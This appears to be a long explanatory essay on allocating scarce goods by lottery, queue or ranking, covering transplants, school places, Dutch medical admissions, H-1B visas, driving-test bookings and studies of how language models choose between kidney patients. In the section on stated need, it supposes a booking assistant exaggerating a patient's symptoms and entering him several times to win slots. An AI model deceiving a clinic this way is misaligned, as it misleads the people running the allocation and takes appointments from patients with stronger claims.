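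A draw among patients within one point of the highest score would sacrifice little expected survival after a transplant. One point is worth 77 days, and the winner would usually be much closer to the top than that. The draw would also stop a minor change in the weights, or a prediction that is off by a few weeks, from moving a patient's chance from 100% to zero. A patient 1.1 points behind would still have no chance, so OPTN would have to justify the one-point cutoff.

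The usual objection to a draw is that patients and surgeons need a predictable order. A patient deciding whether to accept an imperfect kidney wants to know how soon a better one is likely to come. Hospitals have to call patients in, test them and arrange flights. A draw needn't disrupt this preparation, because the computer could draw once for each donor and issue the whole list before anyone makes an offer. It would hardly affect long-term planning for lung patients either, since their scores already change with the donor's location. Kidney patients would lose more, because someone who has waited for years can expect a kidney soon, and a draw could mean more months on dialysis.

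Enforcement is a more serious worry. HRSA can count out-of-sequence allocations only because the match run shows who should have been next. If staff could draw again after a refusal, or run the draw themselves, they could pass off a favour to a hospital as luck. The draw would have to be final before the first offer, and HRSA would need to be able to check it.

A draw would also not make hospitals accept organs faster. If it spread the first ten places among more hospitals, staff would have more calls to make while the organ deteriorated, and more reason to stop following the list. OPTN could limit this by drawing only among patients whose hospitals had already agreed to take the organ, which the proposal for simultaneous offers would make possible.

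## School places, university places and visas

A city has to fill all its school places at once, whereas organs from dead donors arrive one at a time. Most pupils would also accept more than one school. New York, Amsterdam and Chile give some pupils priority, such as those with a brother or sister at the school, and use very large tie-break lotteries to order the rest. Weighted lotteries are less common. The Netherlands long used one for medical school, and the United States began using one for skilled-worker visas in 2026.

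### How deferred acceptance works

New York adopted a method called deferred acceptance for its high schools in 2003–04. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, describe the method, which they helped the city to introduce:

1. Each pupil applies to their first choice. Each school puts its applicants in order, by priority and then by lottery number. It provisionally holds as many as it has places for and rejects the rest.
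2. Each rejected pupil applies to the next school on their list. Each school compares its new applicants with the pupils it is holding, keeps those highest in its order and rejects the rest.
3. The second step repeats until nobody has a further application to make. The schools then offer places to the pupils they are holding.

Suppose two schools, Elm and Oak, have one place each. Nora and Omar prefer Elm, Pia prefers Oak, and all three list the other school second. Nora has priority at Oak because her brother goes there. The pupils are otherwise tied, and a lower lottery number gives higher priority. Omar has number 1, Pia has 2 and Nora has 3.

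| Round | Applications | Elm holds | Oak holds | Pupil without a school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora and Omar to Elm, Pia to Oak | Omar | Pia | Nora |
| 2 | Nora to Oak | Omar | Nora | Pia |
| 3 | Pia to Elm | Omar | Nora | Pia |

Pia gets no place. If she and Omar swapped numbers, she would get Elm and he would get no place. Nora gets a place in all six possible orders of the numbers, and Omar and Pia each get one in three of them.

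Pupils can safely list schools in their true order of preference. When Pia lost Oak, Elm considered her exactly as if she had applied there first. Under Amsterdam's older system, a pupil who lost at one school could apply only to schools that still had room. *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (de Haan, Gautier and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 8% of pupils there avoided applying to their favourite school.

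### One lottery number or several

A city can give each pupil a single lottery number for all schools or a separate number at each school. New York's officials wanted separate numbers, which they thought fairer. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues persuaded them to use a single number by testing both versions on the preferences families had submitted. In simulations for 2006–07, 32,105 of about 78,700 pupils got their first choice with a single number, compared with 29,850 with separate numbers.

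De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in Amsterdam, and *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, 2026) found it in Chile. But separate numbers do slightly better on a looser measure, such as how many pupils get one of their top few choices.

| Place and year of data | First choice, one number | First choice, separate numbers | Separate numbers do better at placing pupils in |
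|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2006–07 | 40.8% | 37.9% | their top eight |
| Amsterdam, 2013 | 89.2% | 83.3% | their top two |
| Chile, 2024–25 | 56.1% | 53.9% | their top four |

If each pupil has one lottery number for all schools, a pupil who loses at their first choice has the same bad number at their second. Drawing a separate number for each school gives the pupil a new chance at the second school, where they may displace someone who put that school first.

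Separate numbers can also leave two pupils wanting to trade places. Suppose Nora has no brother at Oak, and each school holds its own draw. The order is Pia, Omar, Nora at Elm and Nora, Pia, Omar at Oak. Nora loses Elm to Omar and takes Oak from Pia, who then takes Elm from Omar. Nora ends up at Oak and Pia at Elm, though each prefers the other's school. This can't happen with one number per pupil and no priorities, because the pupil with the best number gets their first choice, the next pupil gets their favourite school that still has a place, and so on.

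De Haan and colleagues estimated that 6% of Amsterdam's pupils could gain from such trades under separate numbers, and almost none under one number. The city nevertheless introduced separate numbers in 2015. *Reducing the role of random numbers in matching algorithms for school admission* (2016) describes the public outcry that followed among parents who hadn't expected this. A court refused to let families swap. *The Amsterdam court rules on school choice* (2015) reports that the judge thought trades would harm pupils higher on the waiting lists and make the system unusable in later years. Omar is such a pupil, since Elm ranked him above Nora and he has no school. *Amsterdam school choice* (2015) reports that the city switched to one number for the following year.

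When each pupil has one lottery number for all schools, a bad number counts against them at every school. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' simulation of New York's current system, 71.8% of the luckiest tenth of pupils get their first choice and 1.5% get no place from their list. Among the unluckiest tenth, 13.3% get their first choice and 44.1% get no place. In Chile, which uses a separate number for each school, the gap between the luckiest and unluckiest tenths in getting a first choice is only 16 percentage points.

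Before the draw, however, every pupil is equally likely to get a good lottery number, so Broome's theory gives no obvious reason to prefer a separate number for each school. Shared numbers do more harm among employers, because the same people can win several interviews. Among schools, a shared number mainly makes it easier to see who will be unlucky. A pupil takes only one place, and in the 2006–07 simulations the number of pupils left without one hardly changed, at 5,613 with a shared number and 5,427 with separate numbers.

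### What New York had to disclose

Lottery numbers became much more important in New York in 2021, after the pandemic disrupted tests and grades. Marian, a computer scientist who worked with parents' groups, reports in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* that the city at first refused to tell parents their children's numbers. Officials said the numbers were random but too long for families to understand. Parents filed requests under the state's freedom of information law, and the city relented. By the 2023 round, all middle- and high-school applicants could see their numbers before they applied.

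Each number is a string of 32 characters. The characters rank from 0 to 9 and then from a to f, so a number that starts with 0 is in the best sixteenth. Marian used results that parents shared to confirm how the city sorted the numbers. The city now explains the order and publishes the code that generates the numbers. The code uses no information about the pupil, according to New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions*.

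Parents' results also showed that some schools that appeared to rank applicants were mostly choosing by lottery. Beacon High School asked for essays but gave so many applicants the top score of 400 that a pupil with 400 points and a lottery number starting with 6f wasn't admitted. Another school gave full marks to everyone who submitted an essay. Pupils with poor lottery numbers had spent time on essays that couldn't help them.

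The draw could be unfair even though the code for generating numbers was sound. In 2022, parents found that they could get a new number by cancelling an application and starting again. A family willing to do this up to nine times would have had a 65% chance of getting a number in the best tenth. The city had also promised new numbers for waiting lists, but that year it reused the old ones at some schools. Pupils who had already done well in the draw then received several more offers, while some with no place had no hope of one. Marian reports that parents had suspected the reuse after comparing their waiting-list positions.

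Some suspicions about the draw arose simply from chance. In about one in 32 groups of five friends, all five will have numbers in the worse half, and the draw may look rigged to them. According to Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, Chile has replaced random draws with numbers calculated from pupils' and programmes' identifiers. A pupil still gets a different number for each programme because the calculation includes the programme's identifier.

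### Extra chances for twins

New York's school lottery gives extra weight to twins and other siblings who apply in the same round, though parents could easily miss this. The siblings all receive the best number that any of them drew, so each twin has the same chances as a pupil with two tickets. Against one other pupil in the same priority group, a twin has a two-in-three chance of having the better number.

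The city does this to help siblings get into the same school. But giving them one shared number, drawn once, would also keep them together without putting them ahead of only children. The extra chance therefore needs a separate justification.

A city could use this method to weight a lottery deliberately, by drawing several numbers for pupils with stronger claims and keeping each pupil's best. If Pia had two numbers in the first example, her chance of a place would rise from 50% to 67%, and Omar's would fall to 33%. If she instead had priority over Omar at both schools, he would never get a place. Some oversubscribed American charter schools already use weighted lotteries, as Pathak told doctors during the pandemic.

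### The Dutch medical lottery

Dutch medical schools first filled their places by an equal lottery and later by one weighted by school grades, according to *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions*. In the 1990s, critics cited an applicant who averaged 9.6 out of 10 and repeatedly lost the draw. The system later guaranteed a place to anyone with an average of at least 8.

A large weighted lottery will keep producing cases like this. If 500 excellent applicants each entered three times, with a 60% chance each time, about 32 would lose all three times. The lottery would be working as intended, but each of those applicants could point to a winner with much lower grades.

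The guarantee turned the system into a partial lottery, with a steep drop in the chance of admission below 8. *How Different Medical School Selection Processes Call upon Different Personality Characteristics* reports about 8,500 applications a year for 2,780 places, with around 15% of applicants at 8 or above. If all of those took up their places, about 1,500 would remain for the other 7,200 applicants, an average chance of 21%. Below 8, an applicant's chance rose with their grades.

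From 2000, medical schools could also select some students themselves, on criteria other than grades. At first they chose at most half this way, and the share grew until the national lottery ended with the 2017–18 intake, according to *Lessons learned from 15 years of non‐grades‐based selection for medical school*. *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions* attributes the change to a wish for more control and a feeling that the lottery was unfair. Dutch law has since allowed universities to use lotteries again.

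*Investigating the support for equitable admissions policies in health professions education* reports that inequality in admissions to health programmes rose significantly as the country moved from lotteries to selection. Once selection was the only route, applicants from the wealthiest tenth of households had 1.28 times the odds of admission, and those with a parent in a health profession had 1.27 times the odds. If other applicants had a 30% chance, an applicant with either advantage would have about a 35% chance. Women also had better odds than men. A lottery weighted by grades can also favour wealthy families if their children get better grades, but it can't reward a polished interview or a parent's advice about what selectors want.

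The lottery also let researchers study people whom selectors had turned down. At Maastricht, some applicants failed the school's selection procedure but then won a place in the national draw. *Selection into medicine* compares their later results with those of the students the school had chosen. Maastricht could no longer check its choices this way once it moved to full selection in 2014.

### Visas weighted by wage

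The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign workers for specialist jobs. Employers want more of these visas than the law allows, and until 2026 the government held an equal lottery among the workers they registered. The Department of Homeland Security (2025) replaced it with a lottery that favours higher-skilled and higher-paid workers but still gives employers a chance at every wage level.

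The number of entries depends on which of four wage levels a job offer meets, according to National Law Review. The chances in the table are the department's projections. National Law Review compares them with an average chance of 29.6% under the equal lottery.

| Wage level | Entries | Projected chance | Change from the equal lottery, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (lowest) | 1 | 15.3% | −14.3 |
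| II | 2 | 30.6% | +1.0 |
| III | 3 | 45.9% | +16.3 |
| IV (highest) | 4 | 61.2% | +31.6 |

These projections are exactly proportional to the number of entries, which can't be quite right when each worker can win only once. If one entry gave a 15.3% chance, four would give about 49%. For the same total number of winners, the chance would be somewhat higher at Level I, and somewhat lower at Level IV, than the department projected.

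The Department of Homeland Security's earlier ranking rule, *Modification of Registration Requirement for Petitioners Seeking To File Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2021), would generally have selected the highest wage levels first, but it never took effect. It would have almost entirely shut out Level I workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump H-1B Lottery Proposal Tests Authority to Pick Visa Winners*. The weighted lottery instead halves their projected chance of selection.

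In the first season, registrations fell from 343,981 to 211,600. Level I workers made up 17.7% of those selected, and the share of those selected who had advanced degrees from American universities rose from 57% to 71.5%, according to Wolfsdorf's *H-1B Cap Reached*. Ogletree Deakins reported that the government had filled the quota without a second draw but had not yet released the selection rates, so the projected chances remain untested.

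The weights may explain only part of the fall in registrations. Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* also points to a rise in the registration fee from $10 to $215 and to a rule that stops employers from improving a worker's odds by filing several registrations. A $100,000 fee on new visas may also have discouraged employers. NPR's *Federal judge strikes down Trump's $100K fee on new H-1B visas* (2026) reports that the fee was struck down in June, after registration had closed.

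Lawyers expected someone to challenge the weights as well. A challenger could argue that immigration law requires a random choice among properly filed petitions. A lawyer told Bloomberg Government that courts now defer less to agencies' interpretations of statutes, which could make the rule harder to defend. But nobody had sued by 10 March 2026, while registration was open, according to Biz Legal Services' *No Lawsuits Filed Against Weighted H-1B Lottery* (2026).

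### Are wages the right weights?

The wage levels compare a worker's pay with that of others in the same occupation and area, as Envoy Global's *DHS Final Rule on the Weighted H-1B Cap Selection System* explains. Suppose an experienced museum curator would earn $80,000, which is Level IV for curators in her city, and a new software engineer would earn $130,000, which is Level I for engineers in his. The curator gets four entries and the engineer gets one. This makes sense if the government wants experienced people in every field, but not if it wants the workers employers value most.

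Neither aim shows that the curator has a claim four times as strong as the engineer's. In Broome's theory, a worker's likely contribution to the economy doesn't count towards a claim. If the two have equal claims, the lottery treats the engineer unfairly even if the computer draws perfectly. If nobody has a claim to a visa and only the economic benefit matters, a maximizer would ask why the government doesn't rank the workers, as it planned to in 2021.

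The weights also depend on cutoffs. An employer whose offer falls just short of Level II can double the worker's entries with a small raise. It might also be able to classify the job under an occupation with lower typical pay, so that the same salary reaches a higher level. Ranking workers by wage level would give employers an even stronger incentive to do either.

An allocating agent could make the same mistake with data that are easy to collect. A clinic might weight its draw by how often patients had kept past appointments, since its records already contain this information. Even if the draw were unrigged and the arithmetic correct, patients who had missed visits because they couldn't get time off work would have worse chances each time.

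### What losers object to

The Dutch and American weights drew opposite complaints. Dutch critics objected that excellent applicants could lose. In the United States, small businesses and their lawyers objected that lower-paid workers would win too rarely, according to Biz Legal Services. Because the number of places is fixed, changing the weights to address one complaint makes the other worse.

Many parents in New York thought it unfair to give each pupil a single lottery number. They believed that a separate number for each school would give their children a better chance, although a single number gives more pupils their first choice. In Amsterdam, parents objected to separate numbers once they could see that some pupils wanted to swap school places. People seem to judge these systems partly by the losses they can see, which differ between the two designs.

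Complaints are a poor guide to what the wider public would accept. Only 7% to 9% of the families who answered Marian's surveys had low incomes, compared with about 72% of applicants citywide. The department received 2,731 public comments on the visa rule and changed nothing, so the lack of an early lawsuit is weak evidence that employers accepted it. The Dutch lottery is better evidence that a country can tolerate unequal chances, because it was used to admit medical students for many years. But it lasted only with guaranteed places for the top applicants, and medical schools still dropped it when they could choose for themselves.

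## Appointment booking: queues, bots and false claims

Appointments come free one at a time, whereas school and visa lotteries deal with a whole year's applicants together. Most booking systems give each appointment to whoever asks first. How fair that is depends partly on whether people who miss out will get one later.

### When a queue is fairer than a draw

Hersch and Rowe, in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, distinguish scarcity, where some people will never get the good, from a bottleneck, where everyone eventually gets it. American immigration visas are scarce. About 13 million people entered the government's visa lottery in 2020 for at most 50,000 visas a year, so a queue of that length would take 260 years to clear. Covid-19 vaccines in the United States in 2021 were a bottleneck, because every adult who wanted one eventually got it. Hersch and Rowe argue that an allocator should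 share out chances when a good is scarce and waiting time when there is a bottleneck. Lotteries are therefore the best method for scarce goods, and queues are best for bottlenecks.

Suppose a clinic sees one patient a week from a list of 20, and one new patient joins each week. In a queue, everyone waits 20 weeks. With an equal draw each week, the average wait is also 20 weeks, but 5% of patients win their first draw, about 36% are still waiting after 20 weeks and about 5% are still waiting after 60. The draw makes waits very unequal without giving anyone an appointment they wouldn't have got through the queue.

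Hersch and Rowe find three faults in queues for scarce goods. First, it may be unclear who came first, since one patient may have fallen ill first, another reached the hospital first and a third been diagnosed first. Second, small advantages decide who gets the good. A daycare centre that one of them used gave holiday camp places to the parents who answered an email fastest, which favoured people who work at computers. It later switched to a lottery. Third, people too far back to get anything waste their time waiting, unless they can see where the supply will end and leave.

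A clinic's backlog is a bottleneck if the clinic will see everyone on it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy all want the same cancelled slot. If all three will see the specialist eventually, the slot only shortens one person's wait. Hersch and Rowe warn that any bottleneck looks like scarcity to someone who considers one moment at a time, and they prefer the longer view. On that view, the slot should go to whoever has waited longest, or be assigned by lot if all three joined the list on the same day.

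This holds only for equal claims, the only kind Hersch and Rowe discuss. Their case for queues draws on Tyler John and Joseph Millum, who show that queues equalize people's losses when waiting harms everyone at the same rate. If Ana is getting worse faster than Cy, equal waits harm her more, so urgency has to count as well as waiting time. The list also may not be a bottleneck for everyone, since a ranking rule could keep Cy from ever reaching the top.

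### What a booking page rewards

A booking page that serves people in the order they click takes no account of how long they have been trying, so it isn't a queue in this sense. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) releases a new week of driving tests at 6am every Monday, 24 weeks ahead, and earlier tests can appear at any time, according to its *Driving test appointments*. A learner who has searched for three months has no advantage over one who started this morning.

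Software has an advantage because it can check for openings more often than a person can. Suppose Ben checks a clinic's page once an hour and Ana's assistant checks it every ten seconds. If a slot appears at a random moment, Ben will see it first about once in 720 times. If he gets an assistant that also checks every ten seconds, his chance rises to 50%, and if he sets it to check every five seconds, to 75%. First come, first served is then a weighted lottery, with weights that depend on how often each person's software loads the page. Everyone has a reason to check more often, even though the extra checks don't create more appointments.

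The National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) reports that daily requests to the driving test booking site rose from about 10 million in September 2024 to about 50 million a year later. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) provides around two million tests a year, so at that rate there are roughly 9,000 requests for each test. Bots, programs that search and book automatically, found slots for learners or took them for resale. A £62 test could cost a learner up to £500. Of the 21,656 people who answered a question about resellers in a public consultation, 31% had used one, though people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. When DVSA introduced an important anti-bot measure, developers got round it within a day.

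Some learners also began booking before they had taken a lesson, and others took any free slot in the country and tried to move it later. Learners with tests booked at Inverness lived 133 kilometres away on average. DVSA can't tell how many people want a test, because it counts only those who manage to book one and can't separate their bookings from the bots'.

### Drawing lots to stop resale

Economists had already studied this trade at German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai, where people paid resellers up to $500 for visa appointments that the consulates offered for free. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) explains how these resellers, known as scalpers, operate. A scalper fills the slots with invented names as soon as they open. When a customer pays, the scalper cancels one booking and instantly rebooks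 it in the customer's name. The booking then matches the customer's passport, so an identity check at the door doesn't stop the trade. When a slot goes unsold, often nobody shows up for it.

Hakimov and colleagues propose collecting requests for a fixed period, such as a day, and then holding a lottery if there are too few slots. A cancelled slot goes into the next draw. They call this a batch system in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2021.

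The remedy needs both parts. If the consulate only held back cancelled slots, people who couldn't beat the software would pay a scalper to book in their real names from the start. If it held a draw but never checked identities at the appointment, a scalper could enter thousands of invented names, win nearly every slot and sell them. With both parts in place, the scalper has nothing to sell. When five people want four slots, each has an 80% chance, whether they apply themselves or pay a scalper to do it. If the scalper adds 95 invented names, the chance drops to 4% for everyone, including the scalper's customers.

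A scalper could still threaten to flood the draw with entries unless somebody pays. But once one customer pays, the scalper has a reason to hold back, so nobody else needs to pay, and one fee is unlikely to cover the scalper's costs.

In the 2019 draft, Hakimov and colleagues report an experiment with 240 people in Berlin, divided into groups of one scalper and five appointment seekers. Each round had four slots, and either three or five seekers wanted one. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to a seeker. The scalper could pay 150 points to enter the market and then set a price. Everyone played under both systems. The table gives averages for the last five rounds of each version, when players had some experience.

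| Booking system | People who want the four slots | Scalpers who entered | Scalper's profit (points) | Seeker's payoff (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 22.8 | 37 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | −20.3 | 55 |
| Batch system | 5 | 20.5% | −22.7 | 69 |
| Batch system | 3 | 7.5% | −10.0 | 74 |

(With five seekers, the payoffs account for the limit of four winners.) Scalpers made a profit only when booking was first come, first served and there were more people than slots. Even then, they made less than the 70 points theory predicted, partly because seekers refused about a quarter of the offers they would have gained from accepting. Some scalpers who entered the batch system flooded the draw, but this did not make seekers more likely to pay in the next round.

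Scalping did send slots to people who valued them more. When two of the four slots were taken, the winners ranked 2.1 out of five on average by how much they valued a slot, compared with 3.1 in the batch system. When all four were taken, the gap almost disappeared (2.9 against 3.0). This gives a maximizer little reason to favor scalping, because willingness to pay and benefit were the same thing in the experiment, whereas Ana may be the sickest of the three and the least able to pay.

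In France, the policy research institute IPP (2021) proposed the batch system for residence-permit appointments, which scalpers were also selling. For driving tests, the system would also let DVSA see how many people want a test.

Repeated draws bring back the unequal waits that Hersch and Rowe object to. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving people one ticket for each period they have waited. Suppose three patients with equal claims start together, the clinic sees one patient a week, and a newcomer replaces each winner. With a queue, the clinic would see the original three within three weeks. With equal draws, each of them has a 20% chance of still waiting after four weeks, and extra tickets for time waited cut this to about 10%.

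Delay is a more serious problem for a clinic. If someone cancels a noon appointment that morning, an agent can't spend a day collecting requests for the slot. It could ask patients in advance which short-notice slots they would take, then draw among those patients as soon as a slot opens. Speed would matter again only if the winner didn't answer.

### Britain's ban on booking for others

Britain kept first come, first served for driving tests but restricted who may book. Since 12 May 2026, it has been illegal to book a test for someone else, according to DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026). Learners can change a booking twice, down from six times, and move it only to one of the three nearest test centres.

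A parent or instructor may help, but the learner must make the booking. DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) says that using a third-party app or bot breaches the terms of the service and can lead DVSA to cancel a booking. But DVSA added no identity checks beyond asking learners to declare who they are. A learner who has used both permitted changes can also cancel and rebook to reset the limit.

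The early results are mixed. Between the end of March and the end of July, the share of appointments still free to book rose from 7.7% to 11.8%, but the median wait between booking and test rose from 9.0 to 11.1 weeks. DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) says the agency expected the longer wait because it had closed the unofficial routes to earlier tests. Examiners were also carrying out record numbers of tests, so the increase in free slots can't be attributed to the rules alone. Jervis's *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* (2026) reports that DVSA's main measure of waiting had fallen below 20 weeks by October, after about 2.16 million tests in a year.

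The ban covers honest assistants as well as touts. Instructors who used to manage their pupils' bookings objected, and DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service* acknowledges that "reasonable professionals disagree" about it. The booking page still rewards speed, so people willing to break the rules still have a reason to build bots. A batch draw would make a ban much less necessary, because an assistant that applies once for Ben gives him the same chance as applying himself. Patients who rely on software because of a disability or a language barrier could then keep using it, much as Zocdoc already lets registered agents book with a patient's consent.

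### When stated need raises the chances

An equal draw removes the advantage of booking quickly, but adding weights can give people a reason to lie. Hakimov and colleagues suggest extra tickets for urgent need as well as for long waits. If a clinic relies on patients' own reports of urgency, claiming greater urgency improves a patient's chance of an appointment. An assistant told only to get Cy an appointment may describe his symptoms in whatever way gets him the most tickets, even if Cy never asked it to lie.

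The next table shows what happens to the draw among Ana, Ben and Cy, whose true scores are 5, 3 and 2. The expected benefit is calculated from the true scores.

| What the assistants do | Ana's chance | Ben's chance | Cy's chance | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tell the truth | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3.8 |
| Cy's claims a score of 5 | 38.5% | 23.1% | 38.5% | 3.4 |
| Cy's enters him three times | 35.7% | 21.4% | 42.9% | 3.3 |
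| Cy's does both | 21.7% | 13.0% | 65.2% | 2.8 |
| Ben's and Cy's both claim 10 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 3.0 |
| All three claim 10 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.3 |

If only Ana's assistant is honest, Ana has the worst chance even though her claim is the strongest. A follower of Broome should object as much as a maximizer does, because patients' chances no longer match the strength of their claims. Once everyone reports the maximum claim, the clinic's weighted lottery becomes an equal one.

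Under a ranking rule, exaggeration helps only if it takes someone past the leader, and multiple entries don't help, since three entries scored 2 still lose to one scored 5. In an equal lottery, three entries raise Cy's chance from 33% to 60%. In the weighted lottery, multiple entries and even a small exaggeration raise Cy's chance, but neither makes Cy certain to win.

### Comparing the remedies

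Verifying identity prevents people from entering a draw more than once. A clinic can allow one entry per patient number and check that the person who arrives is the winner. Without the second check, a draw can fail. FIFA held lotteries for 2018 World Cup tickets, but scalpers still operated, and Hakimov and colleagues think stopping them would have required identity checks at the stadium gates. Neither of the clinic's checks would reveal that Cy's 5 should be a 2.

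The clinic could take its weights from records, such as the date of referral or a doctor's grading of urgency. Cy's assistant can't change a referral date. But people can still act early to improve their records. Hakimov and colleagues mention Stockholm, where the wait for a rented flat had reached 20 years and parents put newborn babies on the list. A clinic can limit this by counting waiting time only from a doctor's referral. Records also miss needs that nobody has written down yet, which puts new patients and people who seldom see a doctor at a disadvantage.

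If the clinic has to rely on what patients say, it can use fewer and coarser weights. Suppose urgent patients get two tickets and everyone else gets one. Ana then has a 50% chance, and Ben and Cy have 25% each. The expected benefit is 3.75, almost the same as with the full scores. If Cy falsely claims to be urgent, his chance rises to 40%, and exaggerating more can't raise it further. The drawback, as with the visa wage levels, is that someone just below the cutoff can double their tickets, here with one false answer.

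Coarse classes are also easier to check, and the clinic needs to check only the winner. Suppose a nurse phones whoever wins as an urgent patient, and anyone who made a false claim loses the slot and is left out of the redraw. Cy's 40% chance of winning then helps him only if the nurse misses his false claim. If the nurse catches more than three in eight false claims, Cy does better by telling the truth. The call takes a few minutes, whereas checking every claim before the draw could take all day. The nurse must be careful, though, because a patient who describes real symptoms badly could lose a slot they won fairly.

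Penalties for no-shows address a different problem, wasted appointments. In 2024–25, learners failed to turn up for 52,054 driving tests, about 3% of the total, and DVSA couldn't offer those slots to anyone else. A charge makes invented bookings more expensive, but Hakimov and colleagues point out that scalpers can pass it on to their customers when demand is high. It wouldn't deter Cy, who intends to come, and it falls hardest on patients who can't get time off work. The National Audit Office found that the earlier someone cancels, the more likely it is that someone else will take the slot. A clinic might therefore do better to reward early notice, for example by letting patients who cancel in good time keep the tickets they have earned by waiting.

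## What AI models do when asked to allocate

Instead of choosing a rule for its software to follow, a clinic could give the patients' details to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind most agents, and ask who should get the slot. The rule would then come from the model's training. Researchers have tried this with imaginary kidney patients, and the results of two of their studies seem to conflict on how readily models draw lots.

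### Firm choices between kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), first posted in 2025, tested nine models on pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. Real kidneys are allocated mostly by waiting time, but the study described these patients only by age, drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependants. Nine of the 14 pairs differed in just one of these respects, and the other five involved a trade-off. The study gave each model all 14 pairs 60 times.

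About 17% of people's answers on these pairs went against the majority. The models' answers varied less, with between 0.2% and 6.2% departing from the usual choice, depending on the model.

The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across nearly all the pairs, but the models seldom did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin most often, though still much less often than people. The models still seldom chose the option when it was reworded, for example as "Both patients are too similar".

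In a separate test with eight types of patient, some models chose by a single trait. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even over an older one who was healthier and drank less. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. A clinic's agent that treated urgency this way would always choose the more urgent patient, even over one who was only slightly less urgent and had waited much longer.

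### Random choices between kidney patients

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), who had all worked on the earlier study, found nearly the opposite in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The model could give a transplant to patient A, give it to patient B or decide randomly. The patients were alike except that B had smoked, used drugs or drunk heavily. B had since stopped, and a doctor expected both to do equally well after a transplant.

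When people answered the same question in an earlier study, 67.6% chose A, 3.2% chose B, and the remaining 29% or so chose a random decision. Reasoning models chose A 9.4% of the time, and non-reasoning models 24.7%. Most configurations nearly always decided randomly, but Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A and never decided randomly. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to B about one time in five.

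The models generally agreed with people that B was responsible for the behaviour, but rated deciding on that basis as more unfair (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people). The researchers also examined explanations from five reasoning models. In 279 cases, a model judged B highly responsible and still chose at random, and 97% of those explanations acknowledged B's responsibility and then cited fairness. The researchers sorted the explanations by keyword search, so the 97% figure is rough, and a model's explanation may not reveal what produced its answer.

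Hosseini and colleagues see a stable commitment to equal chances here, but their own checks suggest that reluctance to choose also plays a part. When they gave some of the models a different third option, "decline to choose", the models chose it in 59% of answers, compared with 79% for "decide randomly". Declining leaves the kidney with nobody, so it can't be a way of giving the patients equal chances. The share of random decisions also fell, from 83% to 64%, when each question came in a fresh conversation, without earlier cases and answers.

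### Can both results be right?

| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the patients | Age, drinking, dependants | Past drinking, drug use or smoking |
| Prospects after a transplant | Not stated | Equal, according to a doctor |
| How often models chose chance | Rarely | About four times in five |
| How often people chose chance | More often than any model | About 29% of the time |
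| Oldest and newest models | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Llama 3.3 (December 2024) to DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) |

Hosseini and colleagues think the results are consistent because models decide firmly when they have a reason they accept and draw lots when they don't. In the first study, the patients differed in ways that many people consider relevant, such as age, so the models had a reason to prefer one of them. In the second, the only difference was that B was partly to blame, and most models wouldn't act on that.

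In the first study, three pairs differed only in how much the patients drank, and the models generally chose the lighter drinker. The explanation therefore works only if the models took drinking as a sign of how well the transplant would go, which the doctor's statement ruled out in the second study. Some evidence supports this. When Dickerson and colleagues presented each pair in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the coin for two pairs that differed only in drinking, and two other models did so for one.

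The second study included a similar test with hip surgery, where smoking makes infection more likely and so gives a medical reason to prefer A. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched from always deciding randomly to choosing A in 85% of cases. But across all the models, A's share rose only from 16% for kidneys to 23% for hips, a difference that could be due to chance.

The studies may also disagree partly because they tested different models, and only Llama 3.3 appears in both. Running the newer models on the original 14 pairs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the patients.

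If the explanation is right, the models behave much like a ranking rule that breaks ties by lottery. Neither pattern is a weighted lottery, and neither study included one as an option, so the results can't show whether a model would give Ben a 30% chance if a clinic suggested it. But they do suggest that, without such a suggestion, a model would send Ana to the specialist whenever it accepted the reason for her higher score, even if the scores were 5 and 4.9.

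The outcome also depends heavily on which reasons a model accepts. Most people thought past behaviour should decide who got the kidney, but most models treated the same two patients as tied. There are good arguments for the models' answer, but a clinic that leaves the question to its software may not notice that a choice has been made about whether past behaviour counts.

### Training models on human answers

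Dickerson and colleagues tried to make models choose more like people by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples. They took answers from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs, then trained four small open models on 30 of each person's answers and tested them on the other ten. When the coin was an option, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data.

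Before fine-tuning, none of the four models ever chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they flipped often, but more than 60% of their flips were for pairs where the person had picked a patient. They also didn't flip for more than 75% of the pairs where the person had.

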